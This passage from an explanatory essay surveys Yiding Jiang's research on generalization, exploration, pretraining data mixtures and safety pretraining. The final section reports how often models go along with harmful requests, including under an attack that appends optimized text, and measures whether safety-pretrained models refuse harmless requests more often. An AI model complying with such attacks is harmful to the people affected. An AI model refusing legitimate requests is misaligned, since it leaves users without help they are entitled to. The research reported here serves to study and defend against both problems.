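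However, it scored −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so the models it ranked highest tended to be among the worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it scored only 0.16. The CelebA test used blond men, who were rare in the training data. The models had learned to associate blond hair with women, and they confidently classified these men as not blond. When networks share a mistake like this, they agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't reveal the error.

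Language models that evaluate other AI systems can have the same problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several models judged at which step an AI agent had gone wrong. The judges fell into two families, one that tended to pick early steps and another that picked later ones or found no mistake, so agreement within a family overstated how reliable the judgments were. The study did not test Jiang's methods, but it suggests that anyone applying them to language models should compare models from different families.

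## Choosing what models learn from

Jiang's work on measuring generalization takes a model's training data as given, but his June 2025 essay *The Era of Exploration* is about choosing that data. Jiang uses "exploration" for any decision about what a learner gets to see, such as collecting web pages or trying an unusual move in a game. In this sense, the pretraining that reinforcement learning depends on is exploration that developers do in advance.

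He supports this with the observation that small models often reason much better after training on worked solutions from a larger model. He argues that small models rarely come across good solutions by random sampling, so they benefit from the exploration that went into the larger model. Some people take the improvement as evidence that reasoning doesn't require a large model, but Jiang asks why the small models would then need the larger one's solutions. He thinks it unlikely that they need them because reinforcement learning works badly on small models, since most of its successes before language models involved very small models.

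A known result for the simplest kind of reinforcement learning shows how many attempts exploration can take without prior knowledge. If a task has S possible situations and A possible actions and lasts H steps, the number of attempts needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to SAH²/ε², where ε is how far the learner's result may fall short of the best possible. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples this minimum. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a situation and every possible next word is an action, so S and A are enormous.

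Jiang divides exploration into two kinds. World sampling is the choice of problems or documents to learn from, and path sampling is the choice of what to try within one problem. Pretraining involves only the first, because a single pass over a document exposes everything in it. In reinforcement learning, one attempt reveals only a small part of a problem, so the choice of attempts matters too. A model may learn little from each problem if developers put too many resources into new ones, and it may overfit if they put too many into a few problems. Jiang expects a balance between the two to work best, but he doesn't know what that balance is.

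Path sampling has the clear goal of reducing the model's uncertainty. Jiang suspects that world sampling has no equally clear goal, and that people will end up designing problems in their own fields until there are enough for models to learn from.

Much of this is a forecast. Language models explore mainly by sampling from their own output with some added randomness, and Jiang admits that few better methods have succeeded. He writes that the problem may be very hard, the methods may cost too much, or researchers may not have tried hard enough. His strongest evidence that exploration improves generalization comes from games.

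### Exploration in games

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) begins with a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimates of the long-run reward for making move a from square s. Each square has its own entries, so the agent learns nothing about squares it never visits.

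They compared two agents. One usually made the move with the highest Q and otherwise moved at random. The other chose the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that move from that square, and c sets the strength of exploration. With c = 1 and t = 100, a move tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30, while a move tried twice gets 1.52. Over 100 runs, both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the second reliably found the best route from the new one.

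The main experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played. These games have too many situations for a table to cover, so the agent needs a neural network. It also needs to distinguish uncertainty about future reward that comes from lack of experience, which exploration can fix, from uncertainty that comes from things it can't observe, such as which level it is in.

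The method, Exploration via Distributional Ensemble, gives the network several output heads with different random starting values. Each head predicts a range of possible rewards. For example, two heads might each predict a low, a middle and a high outcome. If both predict 0, 5 and 10, the exploration bonus is 0 because their predictions match, even though the outcomes vary. If one predicts 2, 2 and 2 and the other 8, 8 and 8, the bonus is proportional to the standard deviation between them, which is 3. Jiang's earlier work used disagreement between networks to estimate their error. Here, disagreement between heads directs the agent towards situations whose rewards it hasn't yet learned to predict. Several copies of the agent collect experience at once with bonuses of different strengths, which keeps the data varied even after the agent has learned to play well.

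After 25 million steps of training per game, with five runs each, the method's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its average score was about the same as that of IDAAC, the strongest existing method. Exploring based on both kinds of uncertainty did much worse than exploring based on uncertainty from lack of experience alone. The method's main drawback is the extra computation its additional heads require.

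These are scores on new levels rather than generalization gaps, which would be a poor measure here because an agent that moves at random has no gap. But a higher test score can also come from learning the training levels faster, which Jiang and colleagues count among the benefits of exploration. Unlike the main Procgen scores, the grid experiment separates this effect from better generalization.

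They also tried the method in Crafter, a game that generates a new world for every episode. The supply of training worlds is practically unlimited, so the game mainly tests how efficiently an agent learns across them. Changing only the exploration strategy of an existing agent, Rainbow, raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. A specialized agent with roughly a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%.

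Other kinds of exploration may not help as much. *Explore-Go* (2024), by a different team, describes a Procgen test with a separate agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. The team suspected that this agent explored poorly, and noted earlier findings that exploration methods designed for a single environment can fail when the levels keep changing. Jiang returned to Procgen in a 2024 preprint with Andrew Jesson. According to Jiang, better exploration let their agents make use of more expressive networks and more computing power.

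### Transfer between text games

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025), joint first authors Tajwar and Jiang and their colleagues tested whether a language model that learns to explore in some tasks can then explore in others. They built ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, a murder mystery and customer service conversations. In all of them, the model has to gather hidden information over several turns.

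The team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attempt most training tasks 20 times, with enough randomness to vary the attempts. For each task, they paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They trained the model first to imitate the successful attempts and then to make the better attempt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. After filtering, they had 17,181 attempts for the first stage and 5,260 pairs for the second.

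Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. To measure transfer, the team trained the model on nine groups and tested it on the tenth. In one group, the model has 20 tries to find which of several options gives the highest average reward. Its success rate there rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any training on that kind of problem. But this group had only one test task, so it is a narrow test. Success also rose in the other transfer results the team highlighted, though only slightly in Mastermind. The team warned that the training might not help on some new groups, or might make performance worse. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following barely changed.

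In his essay, Jiang cites this work as preliminary evidence that a fairly small number of environments can teach general exploration. The experiments support a somewhat narrower claim, because all ten groups were text tasks with hidden information and a limited number of turns, so a new group had new content in a familiar form. The method also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, a limit that Jiang also describes for reinforcement learning in general.

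Generating attempts was the most demanding step, so the team also looked for a way to choose the most useful tasks. They measured a task's learning potential by dividing the standard deviation of the model's scores by their average. If scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, the potential is 0.5. If every attempt scores the same, it is 0, because no attempt is better than another. The method estimates learning potential for each group of tasks and adds a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled, similar to the one in the grid experiment.

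Tajwar and colleagues tested this on the game twenty questions, with the topics sorted into easy, medium and hard. After three rounds of 250 tasks, the model's average success rate was 1.4% higher than with random selection, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of four attempts was 3.3% higher. These gains are small and, as the researchers acknowledged, depend heavily on how well the tasks are grouped.

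### Setting the pretraining mixture

Pretraining text comes from different domains, such as web pages, books and code, and developers have to decide how much of each to use. They often test mixtures on small models first, but this takes a lot of computation, and the best mixture for a small model may not suit a large one. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed Adaptive Data Optimization, which adjusts the mixture while the full model trains.

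They first checked whether the order of the data matters, using two very simple models and a fixed set of examples. Through a search that took a lot of computation, they found orders that clearly beat random shuffling, even when the models started from new initial parameters. Good orders therefore exist, at least in simple cases, but they are hard to find with little computation.

The method forecasts how the model's loss in each domain k will fall as training continues, using a curve called a scaling law:

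Lₖ(n) = εₖ + βₖ n^(−αₖ)

Here n is the number of training samples so far, εₖ is the level below which the loss is not expected to fall, βₖ sets the scale of the curve, and αₖ reflects how fast the model is learning. The expected improvement from one more sample is

αₖ (Lₖ(n) − εₖ) / n

Suppose web text has a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 2.6, while code has a loss of 1.4 and a floor of 0.6. If α is the same for both, code offers twice the improvement (0.8 against 0.4), but a rule that favoured the domain with the highest loss would choose web text.

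The method multiplies this expected improvement by the domain's normal share of the data and by a credit score. The score is higher if the model has recently seen more of that domain, because if the loss on code falls when the model has seen little code, the improvement probably came from other domains. The method then blends the result with the average of its earlier mixtures, so the shares change gradually, and gives every domain at least about 1%. It refits the curves throughout training, so each forecast only has to be accurate for a short time.

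The team trained models with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The average scores on seven tests of language and reasoning were:

| Mixture | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Data Optimization | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Natural: each domain in proportion to its amount of text | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| ODM, another method that adjusts during training | 46.1% | – |
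| Balanced: equal shares | 45.7% | 55.7% |
| DoReMi, which uses smaller trial models | 45.5% | 57.5% |
| The Pile's original weights | 45.4% | – |

The new method scored highest at both sizes, but beat the natural mixture by only 0.7 and 0.5 points. The scores have no margins of error, so part of this lead could be due to chance. The natural mixture had a slightly lower loss on held-out text from the Pile, while the new method did better on two collections that were more heavily filtered. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that earlier studies had rarely used the natural mixture as a comparison, and recommended that future studies do so.

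The low overhead is a stronger argument for the method. It added about 20 minutes to a training run of three and a half days, or 0.4%, whereas one round of DoReMi's trial training takes an estimated 760 hours of GPU time. Its main simplification is to treat each domain separately, so it can't predict how much learning from code, for example, will improve performance on mathematics. Its forecasts also consistently overestimated the final loss, probably because they didn't account for the planned reduction in the learning rate late in training.

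### Safety in the pretraining data

The choice of pretraining data can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. Developers usually train models to refuse such requests after pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued that this training suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it, and they tried to prevent the behaviour during pretraining instead. Jiang is the sixth of nine authors, and dblp listed the paper only as a preprint in December 2025. Jiang does not discuss AI risk, alignment or governance in his essay or in the research statement on his homepage.

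The team scored web text from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful, using two automatic classifiers and keeping the higher score. They then made four changes to the data:

- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.
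- **Refusals.** Text with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- **Moral education.** A language model turned these conversations into articles about the ethical issues involved.
- **Harm tags.** The team inserted a special marker into unsafe text, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harmful content.

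The tags can also steer the model as it generates text. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and calculates how likely the harm tag is to come next in each. It discards the half in which the harm tag is most likely and keeps the most likely continuations from the rest.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Straight after pretraining, it was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests then brought it down to a low level for every model. The differences reappeared after further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety:

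| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training | Average on nine ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The full method, including the harm tags, reduced the attack success rate to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the team added tags only after pretraining. Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe than leaving it in, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognize harmful content.

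The average score on ordinary tests hardly changed, but between the original data and the last row of the table, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.7% on GSM8K and from 35.2% to 33.3% on trivia questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model refuses more harmless requests. Its introduction reports a modest increase, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics showed none.

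All these interventions started at the beginning of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is the best time. Jiang is not an author, but the study uses the same interventions and model size. Its models trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining before the interventions started.

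The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the lowest attack success both before and after instruction training, and starting at about 20% worked best after mathematics training. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was best at all three stages, probably because the model had longer to learn what the harm tag meant. But against a stronger attack that adds specially optimized text to a harmful request, models using SafeBeam were much more robust if the interventions had started at 20% or 60%.

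Starting early didn't reduce ordinary abilities. Average accuracy was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% with a start at 20%, 35.6% with a start at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. With SafeBeam, models with an early start refused harmless requests slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more often helpful. Sam and colleagues acknowledged that models with an earlier start also saw more of the safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer.

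Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since taken a different approach to the same problem. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, they kept the unsafe beginning of a passage and had a stronger model rewrite the rest, so that the model in training would learn to continue harmful text safely. The stronger model also compared this rewrite with the original text and with attempts by the model in training, and training reinforced the best ones. This improved safety by 18.5% relative to standard pretraining when they continued training an existing 1.4-billion-parameter model, and by 14.4% when they started from scratch. The method also brings a form of path sampling into pretraining, where Jiang wrote in the essay that there was no obvious way to get more out of a single example except by using a larger model.
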